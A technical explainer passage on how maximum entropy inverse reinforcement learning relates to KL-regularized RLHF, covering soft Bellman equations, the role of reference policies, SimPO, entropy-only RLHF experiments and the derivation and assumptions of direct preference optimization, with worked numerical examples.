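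The 2010 paper calls this log of summed exponentials, log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)), a "softmax". In current machine learning, "softmax" usually means the function that turns a list of values into probabilities. For two actions with values 1.386 and 0, the 2010 softmax is the single number log 5, or 1.609, while the usual softmax is the pair of probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. In the older usage, the function is a softened maximum. Replacing it with an ordinary maximum would turn the recursion into value iteration, a standard method for computing an optimal policy.

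The 2010 paper also adds the reward to V instead of Q when the reward depends only on the state, which can make the formulas confusing to compare. The policy is the same either way, because adding the same amount to the Q of every action in a state doesn't change the actions' relative probabilities.

### Adding a reference policy

To translate the recursion into the notation used for alignment, write r(s,a) for θ·f(s,a), Q(s,a) for log Z(s,a) and V(s) for log Z(s). Then replace the entropy bonus at each state with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from π_ref. The recursion becomes

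Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)],

V(s) = β·log Σ_a π_ref(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/β),

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

These are soft versions of the Bellman equations, which relate the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. At each state, the policy solves the same one-step problem as in the RLHF objective, with Q in place of the reward. Setting γ = 1 and β = 1 and removing π_ref from the formulas gives Theorem 1 again.

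We can check this on the four responses, with a uniform reference over the two tokens, β = 1, and the true reward given at the end. If the first token is a, the two possible endings have exponentiated rewards 4 and 1, so V = log(0.5·4 + 0.5·1) = log 2.5, or 0.916. If the first token is b, V = log(0.5·2 + 0.5·1) = log 1.5, or 0.405. At the start, V = log(0.5·2.5 + 0.5·1.5) = log 2. The policy therefore chooses a first with probability 0.5·2.5/2 = 0.625, then a again with probability 0.5·4/2.5 = 0.8. The probability of aa is the product, 0.5, which matches the whole-response calculation.

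A reference distribution had already appeared within IRL. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, minimize the KL divergence from the distribution Q(τ) of paths under a baseline policy. They also require the feature counts to match only within a tolerance, because the counts come from a limited sample. The Lagrangian step then gives

P(τ) = Q(τ)·exp(θ·f(τ))/Z(θ),

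which is a reference distribution multiplied by exponentiated reward. Their main aim was to learn without knowing the transition probabilities. They estimate the gradient from sampled paths, weighting each by its target probability relative to its probability of being sampled. Both contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel.

On a grid of 2,500 squares where moves often failed, Boularias and colleagues' method learned a reward similar to the expert's from only ten demonstrations and some extra sampled paths. A maximum entropy method that first had to estimate the transitions failed to learn that the goal was valuable. They attribute this failure mainly to its inaccurate transition model, so the result is weak evidence about which baseline policy is best.

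### When a uniform reference differs from entropy

The original maximum entropy method corresponds to a uniform reference over paths, which can differ from a policy that chooses uniformly at every state. The 2008 paper gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B, which can be pictured as one direct road and another road that later splits in two. Maximizing path entropy gives each route probability 1/3, so the road that splits has total probability 2/3. Penalizing KL divergence from a uniform choice at each junction gives the direct road probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each.

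In the entropy version, the split adds log 2 to the soft value of the road leading to it, because more options raise entropy. With a uniform reference at each junction, the split adds nothing. If every state offers n actions and every path has the same number of steps, the two versions agree, because a uniform reference only subtracts β·log n at each step. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) also restricts the comparison to paths of equal length when it identifies maximum entropy IRL with relative entropy IRL under a uniform baseline policy.

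Ziebart and colleagues considered the 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 split a defect of the rival model that applied the exponential separately at each junction. The routes were equally good, yet their probabilities depended on where the roads divided. Their objection is reasonable for a model meant to infer preferences between routes. But with an explicit reference policy, the designer may have intended that same split.

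### Learning the weights in the causal version

The gradient in the causal version is again the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's. Each round of learning computes a policy with the backward recursion, runs it forward through the transition probabilities to get its expected feature counts, and then adjusts θ. Gleave and Toyer write the gradient with the opposite sign because they minimize the negative of the function that the 2010 paper in effect maximizes.

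Gleave and Toyer also show how to replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. The gradient is then the difference between how changes in the network's parameters would affect the reward of the demonstrations and how they would affect the reward of the model's own behaviour. The method loses its maximum entropy justification, because there are no longer fixed feature counts to match, but it is still a maximum likelihood method. They report that it seems to work well in practice.

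Allowing for imperfect demonstrations can make a large difference. In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues generated five noisy 100-step demonstrations of hovering in a helicopter simulator. An earlier method performed poorly because it searched for a cost function that made the demonstrations optimal, and none existed. The causal entropy method learned costs whose optimal controller did at least as well as the demonstrations under the original cost function. This result is guaranteed only when the costs are quadratic.

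### Inference and control

If we hold θ fixed in the causal Lagrangian, f̃ contributes only a constant, so we need only choose the policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy. Maximum entropy IRL therefore solves a control problem as one step of an inference problem. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that the soft value appears in both, as the logarithm of the normalizer in the model of the expert for inference and as the highest entropy-regularized return available from a state for control. IRL then adjusts θ until the policy matches the demonstrations, whereas alignment optimizes the policy for a fixed reward.

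The exponential form has a different justification in each field. In IRL, it is the distribution we infer when we know only some averages. If people's behaviour doesn't follow that distribution, the inferred reward can be wrong. For example, the path formula implies that opening a third route leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Suppose the new route is almost identical to one of the old ones, and drivers treat the pair as a single option. The formula will then overestimate how often they use the pair, and fitting it to their behaviour may distort the weights.

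In alignment, the exponential form is the solution to a control problem and follows from the developer's decision to penalize KL divergence. The reward may still depend on a similar assumption about people, since developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model to fit it to human comparisons.

The temperature β also plays a different role in the two settings. Since only the ratio r/β affects behaviour, IRL can set β to 1 and let the size of θ reflect how consistently the demonstrator chooses high-reward paths. In alignment the reward already has a scale, so the choice of β changes the policy. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that a single parameter is too rigid to describe how randomness varies in real behaviour, and adds weights that let the randomness differ between states.

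| | Maximum entropy IRL (inference) | KL-regularized alignment (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Features, and the demonstrator's average feature counts | A reward and a reference policy |
| Solved for | Reward weights θ, together with the policy they imply | The policy π* |
| Prior | Uniform over paths in the original method; a baseline policy's paths in relative entropy IRL | π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning |
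| Temperature | 1 by convention, with its effect absorbed into the size of θ | β, which the developer chooses |
| Normalizer | Z(θ), a sum over paths that changes whenever θ changes | Z, a sum over responses to a prompt that stays constant while the policy trains |
| Data | Demonstrations | Usually comparisons to fit the reward, then responses sampled from the model |

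## What changes when a pretrained model replaces the uniform prior?

The original maximum entropy method starts from a uniform distribution over paths, while RLHF starts from a model that already writes fluent text. We can rewrite either problem as the other, so the two are nearly the same algebraically. But the prior determines how much of the behaviour the reward has to explain, and therefore which reward an observer will infer.

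### Rewriting one problem as the other

For a fixed set of n responses, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is log n − H(π). With a uniform reference, the RLHF objective is therefore

E[r(y)] + β·H(π) − β·log n.

The last term doesn't depend on π, so the best policy maximizes expected reward plus β times entropy. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive that policy without a reference policy, as exp(r(y)/β)/Z with Z = Σ_y exp(r(y)/β). Their Z is n times the Z for a uniform reference, which raises the soft value by β·log n but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

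To go the other way, we split the logarithm in the KL penalty:

E[r(y)] − β·D_KL(π‖π_ref) = E[r(y) + β·log π_ref(y)] + β·H(π).

Maximizing reward r with a KL penalty is the same as maximizing r′(y) = r(y) + β·log π_ref(y) with an entropy bonus. Both have the same optimal policy, since exp(r′(y)/β) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Rafailov and colleagues' *From r to Q* describes token-level PPO as giving every token a reward of β·log π_ref(a|s), adding the reward model's score at the final token, and giving the policy an entropy bonus. At β = 0.1, the reference term is −0.07 for a token with reference probability 0.5 and −1.38 for a token with a probability of one in a million. The reference therefore works like a second reward, which scores each token by how natural it is in context. With a uniform reference over 50,000 tokens, the term would be −1.08 for every token, regardless of context.

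This conversion holds for only one value of β, because r′ itself contains β. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The KL-regularized policy keeps those probabilities at every β. At β = 1, the converted reward r′ is 1.386 higher for the second response. If we keep that r′ and raise β to 10, the probabilities under the entropy-regularized policy become 0.465 and 0.535, and raising β further moves them towards an even split. A developer who raises β to make a model more cautious would have to recompute r′ each time.

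### What a uniform prior assumes about text

Snoswell and colleagues say that maximum entropy IRL aims to find a "most non-committal" reward among those that fit the demonstrations. But a uniform prior over text puts almost all its probability on gibberish. Suppose that at each point in a 100-token response, about 20 of the 50,000 possible tokens would continue the text sensibly. Then only about one response in 10³⁴⁰ is sensible throughout. If all sensible responses had one reward and all others had a lower one, the gap between the two rewards would have to be about 782β for a maximum entropy policy to produce a sensible response even half the time.

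The uniform prior also depends on the length limit. Among all strings of up to 100 tokens, 99.998% have exactly 100, so a uniform distribution over whole responses almost always produces one of the maximum length. With no limit, there is no uniform distribution over strings. We could instead choose each token uniformly, with the end token as one of the 50,000 options, but responses would then average 50,000 tokens. The KL penalty from this token-by-token reference includes β·log 50,000 for every token. Because the number of tokens varies, the penalty is no longer negative entropy plus a constant.

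The probability of a sentence under a uniform prior also depends on the vocabulary used to divide up the text. If a sentence has ten tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, its probability is about one in 10⁴⁷. If the same sentence is instead divided into 50 characters, each drawn uniformly from an alphabet of 100, its probability is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

With a pretrained reference, the reward only has to specify what should change. If two responses have the same reward, the soft-optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference, so the reward can measure only politeness while grammar and factual knowledge come from the pretrained model. The policy also keeps faults that the reward doesn't penalize, such as a common misconception that the reference often repeats.

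A uniform prior also gives every string a nonzero probability, so a large enough reward can make any string likely. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, no finite reward can raise it. The softmax at the end of a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, but that probability can be very small. A response with reference probability 10⁻⁴⁰ needs a reward about 92β above the soft value of the prompt to become nearly certain.

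Some responses have a probability of exactly zero when text-generation software discards unlikely tokens. Zhang includes such adjustments in the sampler's probabilities and assumes that the sampler and the trained model give positive probability to the same set of responses. Outside that set, the log-ratio is undefined and behaviour provides no evidence about the reward.

### One behaviour, two inferred rewards

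Suppose a model gets a question it can't answer. It can output "I don't know" or a guess. After training, it gives each response half the time.

An observer with a uniform prior calculates β·log(0.5/0.5) = 0 for both responses and infers that they have equal rewards. Another observer knows that before training the model admitted ignorance with probability 0.2 and guessed with probability 0.8. That observer calculates β·log(0.5/0.2) = 0.916β for admitting ignorance and β·log(0.5/0.8) = −0.470β for guessing, and so infers that admitting ignorance has the higher reward, by β·log 4, or about 1.39β.

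Both rewards fit the behaviour exactly, so further samples from the trained model couldn't distinguish them. Converting the second observer's reward from the KL form to the entropy form adds β·log(0.2/0.8), or −1.386β, to the gap, which makes it zero, as the first observer found. The first observer's reward explains all of the behaviour, while the second's explains only how training changed it. If the model had instead admitted ignorance 80% of the time before training, the second observer would infer a reward for guessing from the same final behaviour.

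An inferred reward is therefore always relative to a prior. Replacing one reference π₁ with another, π₂, adds β·log(π₁(y)/π₂(y)) to the inferred reward of each response. For example, if we measure an aligned model against the original pretrained model instead of the SFT model, the inferred reward includes the changes from supervised fine-tuning as well as those from later training. The added term doesn't depend on the trained policy, so it cancels when we compare two policies that share a reference and a temperature, but not when we apply an implicit reward to another base model.

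In alignment, the prior is the reference model, and a developer can usually keep a copy of it and compute its probabilities directly. An analyst studying drivers has to assume a prior, because there is no record of how a driver behaved before forming any preferences.

### The baseline policy in relative entropy IRL

Boularias and colleagues had already used a baseline policy as the reference in 2011. In their method, the tolerance for error in the feature counts affects how strongly the result depends on that baseline.

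We can see this by applying their method to the two responses, with β = 1 and a single feature that equals 1 for the response that admits ignorance. The baseline gives that response probability 0.2, and the demonstrations contain it half the time. Matching the demonstrations exactly gives the feature a weight of log 4, or 1.386, as before. If the feature's average may differ from its average in the demonstrations by up to 0.1, the permitted distribution closest to the baseline gives that response probability 0.4, and the weight drops to 0.981. With a tolerance of 0.3 or more, the weight is zero and the method returns the baseline unchanged.

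Boularias and colleagues set the tolerance with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. The tolerance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so the method relies less on its prior and follows the demonstrator more closely as the data grows.

The mathematics allowed an informative baseline, but early work made little use of one. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the baseline as uninformed and effectively leading to a uniform distribution over trajectories. A later method, guided cost learning, replaced it with a policy that improves along with the current estimate of the reward. The method's advantage over maximum entropy IRL disappeared when the transitions were easy to estimate. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, where the maximum entropy method had to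 estimate only one unknown property of the transitions, both methods learned a reward close to the expert's from ten demonstrations.

Prior knowledge did help in their last experiment, where it gave the policy search a starting point, although the formula for the reward didn't include it as a prior. The task was a children's game of swinging a ball on a string into a cup. The researchers recorded 17 human attempts and used ten of them to infer a reward with 290 features. Searching all possible movements for a good policy was infeasible, so they began each search from one of the other seven recordings, altered slightly so that the ball missed the cup. The resulting policy caught the ball every time once the method had 1,000 sampled paths to learn from.

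### SimPO

Language models can benefit from a good starting point in the same way, which raises the question of whether they need an explicit reference at all. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, propose a method that trains on comparisons without one. DPO scores a response by its implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), and trains the policy so that preferred responses score higher. SimPO uses a different score:

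s(x, y) = (β/|y|)·log π(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is β times the average log-probability per token. SimPO then applies the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed margin m, which is a positive number, so the probability of the recorded preference is σ(s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l) − m) for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

Meng and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the reference. The first is that training takes less time and memory. SimPO reduced running time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% in their tests, although they acknowledge that a more careful implementation of DPO could match the memory saving. The second is that a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, without using the reference. DPO's implicit reward can disagree with those probabilities: in almost half of the training pairs it ranked correctly, the rejected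 response had a higher average log-probability.

That mismatch isn't necessarily a failure. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.8, and the preferred response's reward is higher by β. The soft-optimal policy then gives the preferred response a probability of only 0.405. It remains less likely because the reference favoured the other response so strongly. Whether it should become the more likely one depends on how much the developer trusts the reference compared with the preference data.

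SimPO nevertheless outperformed DPO when Meng and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in four setups. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against its own. After correcting for the judge's tendency to favour long answers, SimPO's win rate was 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points higher than DPO's. SimPO also led by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

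They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rates for two of the setups, both using Mistral 7B. In the "Base" setup they fine-tuned the pretrained model themselves, and in the "Instruct" setup they started from a released chat model.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
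| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without length normalization, the score is β·log π(y|x). This score tends to fall as a response gets longer, so when the preferred response is the longer one, training has to raise its token probabilities a lot to compensate. The resulting models wrote long, repetitive text.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show how SimPO relates to maximum entropy. Rearranging the policy π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z gives r(x, y) = β·log π(y|x) + β·log Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β·log Z cancels and leaves β·log π(y_w|x) − β·log π(y_l|x). They state that length normalization and the margin are later practical additions that don't follow from this derivation. Yet the table shows that length normalization is essential to SimPO's success. The version nearest to the entropy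 formula did worse than DPO, so SimPO's benchmark results are poor evidence for a uniform prior.

SimPO's margin may partly replace the reference model. DPO's score difference is β·log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) minus β·log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)), and the second term acts as a margin that varies from pair to pair. To reach a given score difference, the policy must favour the preferred response more strongly if the reference already favoured it, and less strongly if the reference favoured the rejected one. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair. When Çağatan and Akgün trained a small model with DPO, the reference's log-ratio, averaged over each batch, stayed within a fairly narrow range, which makes a constant a plausible substitute. Individual pairs could still vary much more than the batch averages.

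Models trained with SimPO also stayed reasonably close to the reference model without a penalty. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a small learning rate, varied preference data, and the ability of language models to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew. They measured the divergence only on preferred responses, so it is limited evidence about the model's other responses. They also warn that, without explicit regularization, a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while producing degenerate text.

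### Entropy-only RLHF

SimPO learns from a fixed set of responses, most of which are already fluent. In ordinary RLHF, the model generates new responses throughout training and can produce text outside the reward model's training data. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in that setting.

They trained models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset. Their algorithm, RLOO, compares the reward of each sampled response with the average reward of the others for the same prompt. The KL version used the reward

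r(x, y) − β·(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)),

and the entropy version used

r(x, y) − (β/|y|)·log π(y|x).

They divided by length because a model can otherwise increase its entropy bonus by writing more. The optimizer and the rest of the training procedure were the same. GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' summaries against the dataset's reference summaries.

The experiments tested for over-optimization, where a model's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its text falls. With the entropy bonus, models of all three sizes quickly over-optimized at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, whatever the bonus's strength, although KL-penalized training works well at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, training with the bonus was stable for the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized even at 5·10⁻⁸ and never improved on its SFT starting point, but it trained successfully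 at 10⁻⁶ with the KL penalty.

Even in the stable runs, the entropy bonus doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. The 1-billion-parameter model improved about as much at 10⁻⁷ with the bonus set to zero. Entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in the over-optimized ones. Çağatan and Akgün treat this as a correlation, but if high entropy protected the model, one would expect the opposite pattern.

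They also tried tightening PPO's clipping limit, which restricts how much each update can change the policy, from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimized. When they rewarded low entropy instead, it worked for the 1-billion-parameter model, but with the 2.8-billion-parameter model it either stalled learning or allowed over-optimization.

Their explanation is that the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards text on which the reward model is reliable, while an entropy bonus does not. This agrees with the algebra, since an entropy bonus matches a KL penalty only if the reward also includes β·log π_ref, which the experiment left out. The two versions therefore had different optimal policies, so the failure of the entropy version doesn't contradict the formal equivalence.

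The two versions also differ in more than the reference. The KL version sums its penalty over all the tokens, while the entropy version averages over them. For a 50-token summary, the same β therefore gives the log-probability one-fiftieth as much weight in the entropy version. Çağatan and Akgün searched over several strengths, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They ran each configuration with a single random seed, so the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model could be partly chance. They had hoped to include a second dataset of conversations, but couldn't get the DPO baseline to work reliably on it.

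Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO succeeds where online entropy training fails partly because the fixed dataset and the margin serve some of the same purpose as a reference. Their own tests of SimPO on the summarization task give more support to the learning rate as an explanation. At 10⁻⁶, a rate that works for DPO, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized with every margin they tried, and larger margins made the problem worse. At 2·10⁻⁷ it did much better. A low learning rate keeps the model near its starting point, which in these experiments was the SFT model, the usual choice of reference. Using a reference does not guarantee that a model won't over-optimize, since DPO can also do so.

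## How does direct preference optimization do without a reward model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without RLHF's reward model. This works because the soft-optimal formula gives each reward exactly one best policy. One can therefore look for the policy directly, instead of first finding the reward that best fits people's choices and then computing its policy.

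### The derivation

Rafailov and colleagues start from the soft-optimal policy for a prompt x:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x).

Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The first term depends only on the probability of one response under two models. The second contains Z(x), a sum over all possible responses, which has too many terms to compute.

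The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, that difference is

β·log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + β·log Z(x) − β·log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − β·log Z(x).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so β·log Z(x) appears once with each sign and cancels. The probability that a person prefers y_w is therefore

σ(β·log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

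In the four-response example with β = 1, aa has reward 1.386 and ba has reward 0.693. Their log-ratios under π* are 0.693 and 0. The rewards and the log-ratios both differ by 0.693, so a person prefers aa to ba with probability 2/3.

In practice we don't know π*. The last step puts the policy we are training, π, in its place and looks for the π that makes the recorded choices most probable. This means minimizing the negative log-likelihood:

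L(π) = −E[log σ(β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))],

where the average runs over the recorded comparisons. This is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with the implicit reward r̂(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of a separate network's output.

The same cancellation works for rankings. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice has probability exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the remaining responses, so the factor Z(x)^β cancels in every fraction. In the example, the ranking aa, ba, ab has probability (4/7)·(2/3), or 0.381, whether we compute it from the true rewards or from the log-ratios.

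### The loss for one pair

In an example with β = 0.1, the reference model gives y_w a log-probability of −42 and y_l a log-probability of −40. Training starts from the reference model, so both implicit rewards are initially zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. After some training, the log-probabilities are −40 and −45. The log-ratios are then 2 and −5, and the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.5. Their difference, the margin, is 0.7. The model now predicts the recorded choice with probability σ(0.7) = 0.668, and the loss is 0.403.

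The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β·E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w))·(∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))].

A gradient descent step therefore pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong outcome, and it sets the size of the push. It is 0.5 at the start of the example and 0.332 after training. Had training moved the implicit rewards the other way, to −0.5 and 0.2, it would be 0.668. (The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues' paper swaps the two responses partway through this calculation. The formula in their main text is the right one.)

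The weight matters. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) without the weight. On a summarization task, the trained model repeated the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to lowering the likelihood of rejected responses without limit.

In DPO, a pair's average loss is lowest, and the pair stops changing the policy, when σ(margin) equals the fraction of people who choose y_w. If that fraction is 73%, the margin is about 1. At β = 1, this margin multiplies the odds of y_w against y_l by 2.72, relative to the reference. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. This is how β limits the policy's movement even though the loss contains no explicit KL penalty. The limit requires that some people choose y_l, because if a pair appears in the data with only one label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

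DPO needs less memory than RLHF, with two models loaded instead of four by Xiao and colleagues' count. The reference model can also be dropped from memory during training, because it never changes and its values can be computed in advance. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sums the token log-probabilities of each response and computes all the reference values before the first update, so only the policy stays in memory.

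### One reward from each class

Z(x) cancels because comparisons don't reveal a prompt's overall level of reward. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since f(x) cancels in every comparison. They also have the same soft-optimal policy, since exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both the policy's numerator and its denominator, Z(x), and so cancels.

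Rafailov and colleagues then prove that, for a fixed β and a fixed reference that gives every response positive probability, each class contains exactly one reward of the form β·log(π/π_ref). Subtracting the soft value, β·log Z(x), from any reward in the class gives β·log(π*/π_ref), by the formula for the reward above. To see that this reward is unique, suppose two policies π and π′ have implicit rewards that differ by f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x)·exp(f(x)/β). Both sides must sum to one over all responses, so exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and f(x) = 0.

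In the example, the rewards of aa, ab, ba and bb are 1.386, 0, 0.693 and 0, and the soft value is 0.693. Subtracting the soft value from each reward gives 0.693, −0.693, 0 and −0.693, which are the log-ratios of π* to the reference. Adding 10 to every reward also raises the soft value by 10, to 10.693, so the log-ratios stay the same.

Writing the reward as a log-ratio therefore fixes the soft value of every prompt at zero, but doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model could express. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the soft value also explains some of PPO's instability. Leaving it out of PPO's objective can make the gradient estimates noisy, and PPO has to approximate it with a learned value function or another baseline.

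### What the derivation assumes

The argument requires that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class can express the optimal policy, that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and that the data have enough coverage.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single reward and a single level of noise. A reward difference of 1 must give the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred on every prompt, whether about arithmetic or poetry. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) relaxes the noise assumption by learning a noise scale for each prompt and using the recorded strength of each preference. Applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its best variant won 68% and 65% of comparisons against matched DPO models on two evaluation panels, as scored by a reward model and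 adjusted for ties. That variant also normalizes by length, so the different noise scales may account for only part of the gain.

The closed form for π* comes from maximizing over all possible distributions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so it can't set each probability separately. DPO with unlimited data still finds the same policy as RLHF if the network can express the true reward as an implicit reward. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest fit, which depends on how often the data compare each pair of responses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise proves that exact DPO and exact RLHF perform equally well when the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy.

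A language model's softmax normally provides full support, but coverage is harder to get. Suppose the data for the four-response example compare only aa with ba. Any policy that makes aa twice as likely as ba then minimizes the loss. π* is one such policy, but so is a policy that gives aa, ba, ab and bb probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.96 and 0.01, and so almost always writes ab, one of the two worst responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that the loss doesn't constrain the policy on responses that the data don't cover.

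Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs a condition they call global coverage to guarantee convergence to the optimum. When the responses in the data come from the reference policy, this means that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) stays below some constant C for every policy π and every response. Since π could put all its probability on the rarest response, C must be at least the number of possible responses, about 10⁴⁷⁰ for 100 tokens. The condition is therefore useless for text if taken literally, and DPO has to rely on the network to generalize from the responses in the data to similar ones. Song and colleagues show that a weaker condition, which covers only policies near the reference, is enough for online reinforcement learning. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), any method that learns only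 from a fixed set of comparisons must depend on coverage to some extent.

The substitution into the Bradley–Terry model is valid even if π* itself does not make the preferred response the more likely one, although Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this additional condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

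In the first test, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and an existing classifier rewarded positive sentiment. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores determined the preferred response in each of the six pairs per opening. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could plot it against KL divergence from the reference. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, including a version of PPO that trained on the true reward. PPO and DPO share an objective, so this result reflects how well each method optimizes it. The higher-scoring continuation always won, so the labels had no noise and the test didn't depend on people following the Bradley–Terry model.

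The second task was to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, starting from a fine-tuned GPT-J model and an existing set of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the generated summaries with human-written ones. At sampling temperature 0, PPO's best setting, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. (Sampling temperature controls the randomness of generated text and is unrelated to β.) PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's at higher temperatures. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone barely improved on the starting model.

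People also compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 respondents, the margin of error is about six percentage points if their judgments were independent. When GPT-4 judged the same two methods, DPO won 54% of the time with a prompt that called for a concise summary, but only 47% with one that didn't. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because GPT-4's judgments with it agreed better with people's overall. They also tested both models on news articles, which were absent from the training data. There, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

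The third task was single-turn dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, using Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model that wrote those responses wasn't available, so Rafailov and colleagues made a reference model by fine-tuning Pythia on the preferred responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own preferred responses. It did about as well as choosing the best of 128 samples with a reward model. This is weak evidence about PPO, because best-of-128 was only a rough stand-in for it. They used that stand-in because the one PPO model they tested was a public release that they couldn't get to outperform the base model.

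Sun and van der Schaar cite later studies in which carefully tuned PPO does better than DPO. But DPO remains in use. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports experiments on GPT-4.1-mini that used OpenAI's DPO service. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training open models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 150,000 to 260,000 preference pairs, with a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. It sets β to 5, which for a 50-token response gives the log-ratio a weight of 0.1, the default in the 2023 DPO paper. With this division, the β·log Z(x) terms in the derivation no longer cancel if the two responses differ in length.

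### In what sense this is inverse reinforcement learning

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options, as Zeng and colleagues do. A person is assumed to pick each option with probability proportional to exp(κ·r), where r is the option's reward and κ measures how reliably the person picks high-reward options. (They write κ as β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight.) With two options and κ = 1, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Inverse reinforcement learning usually means inferring a reward from demonstrations.

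DPO's gradient is easier to compute than maximum entropy IRL's because it needs only two responses, y_w and y_l, which are already in the data. In maximum entropy IRL, each gradient step requires working out how the model would behave.

DPO is inverse reinforcement learning in the sense that it infers a reward from human judgments. It represents each candidate reward by the soft-optimal policy that reward would induce. This policy describes the model being trained. The people who supply the data only need to compare responses, so it doesn't matter how they would write their own. The KL weight β therefore does not describe how people behave. Under the derivation's assumptions, changing β changes the policy but not the inferred reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

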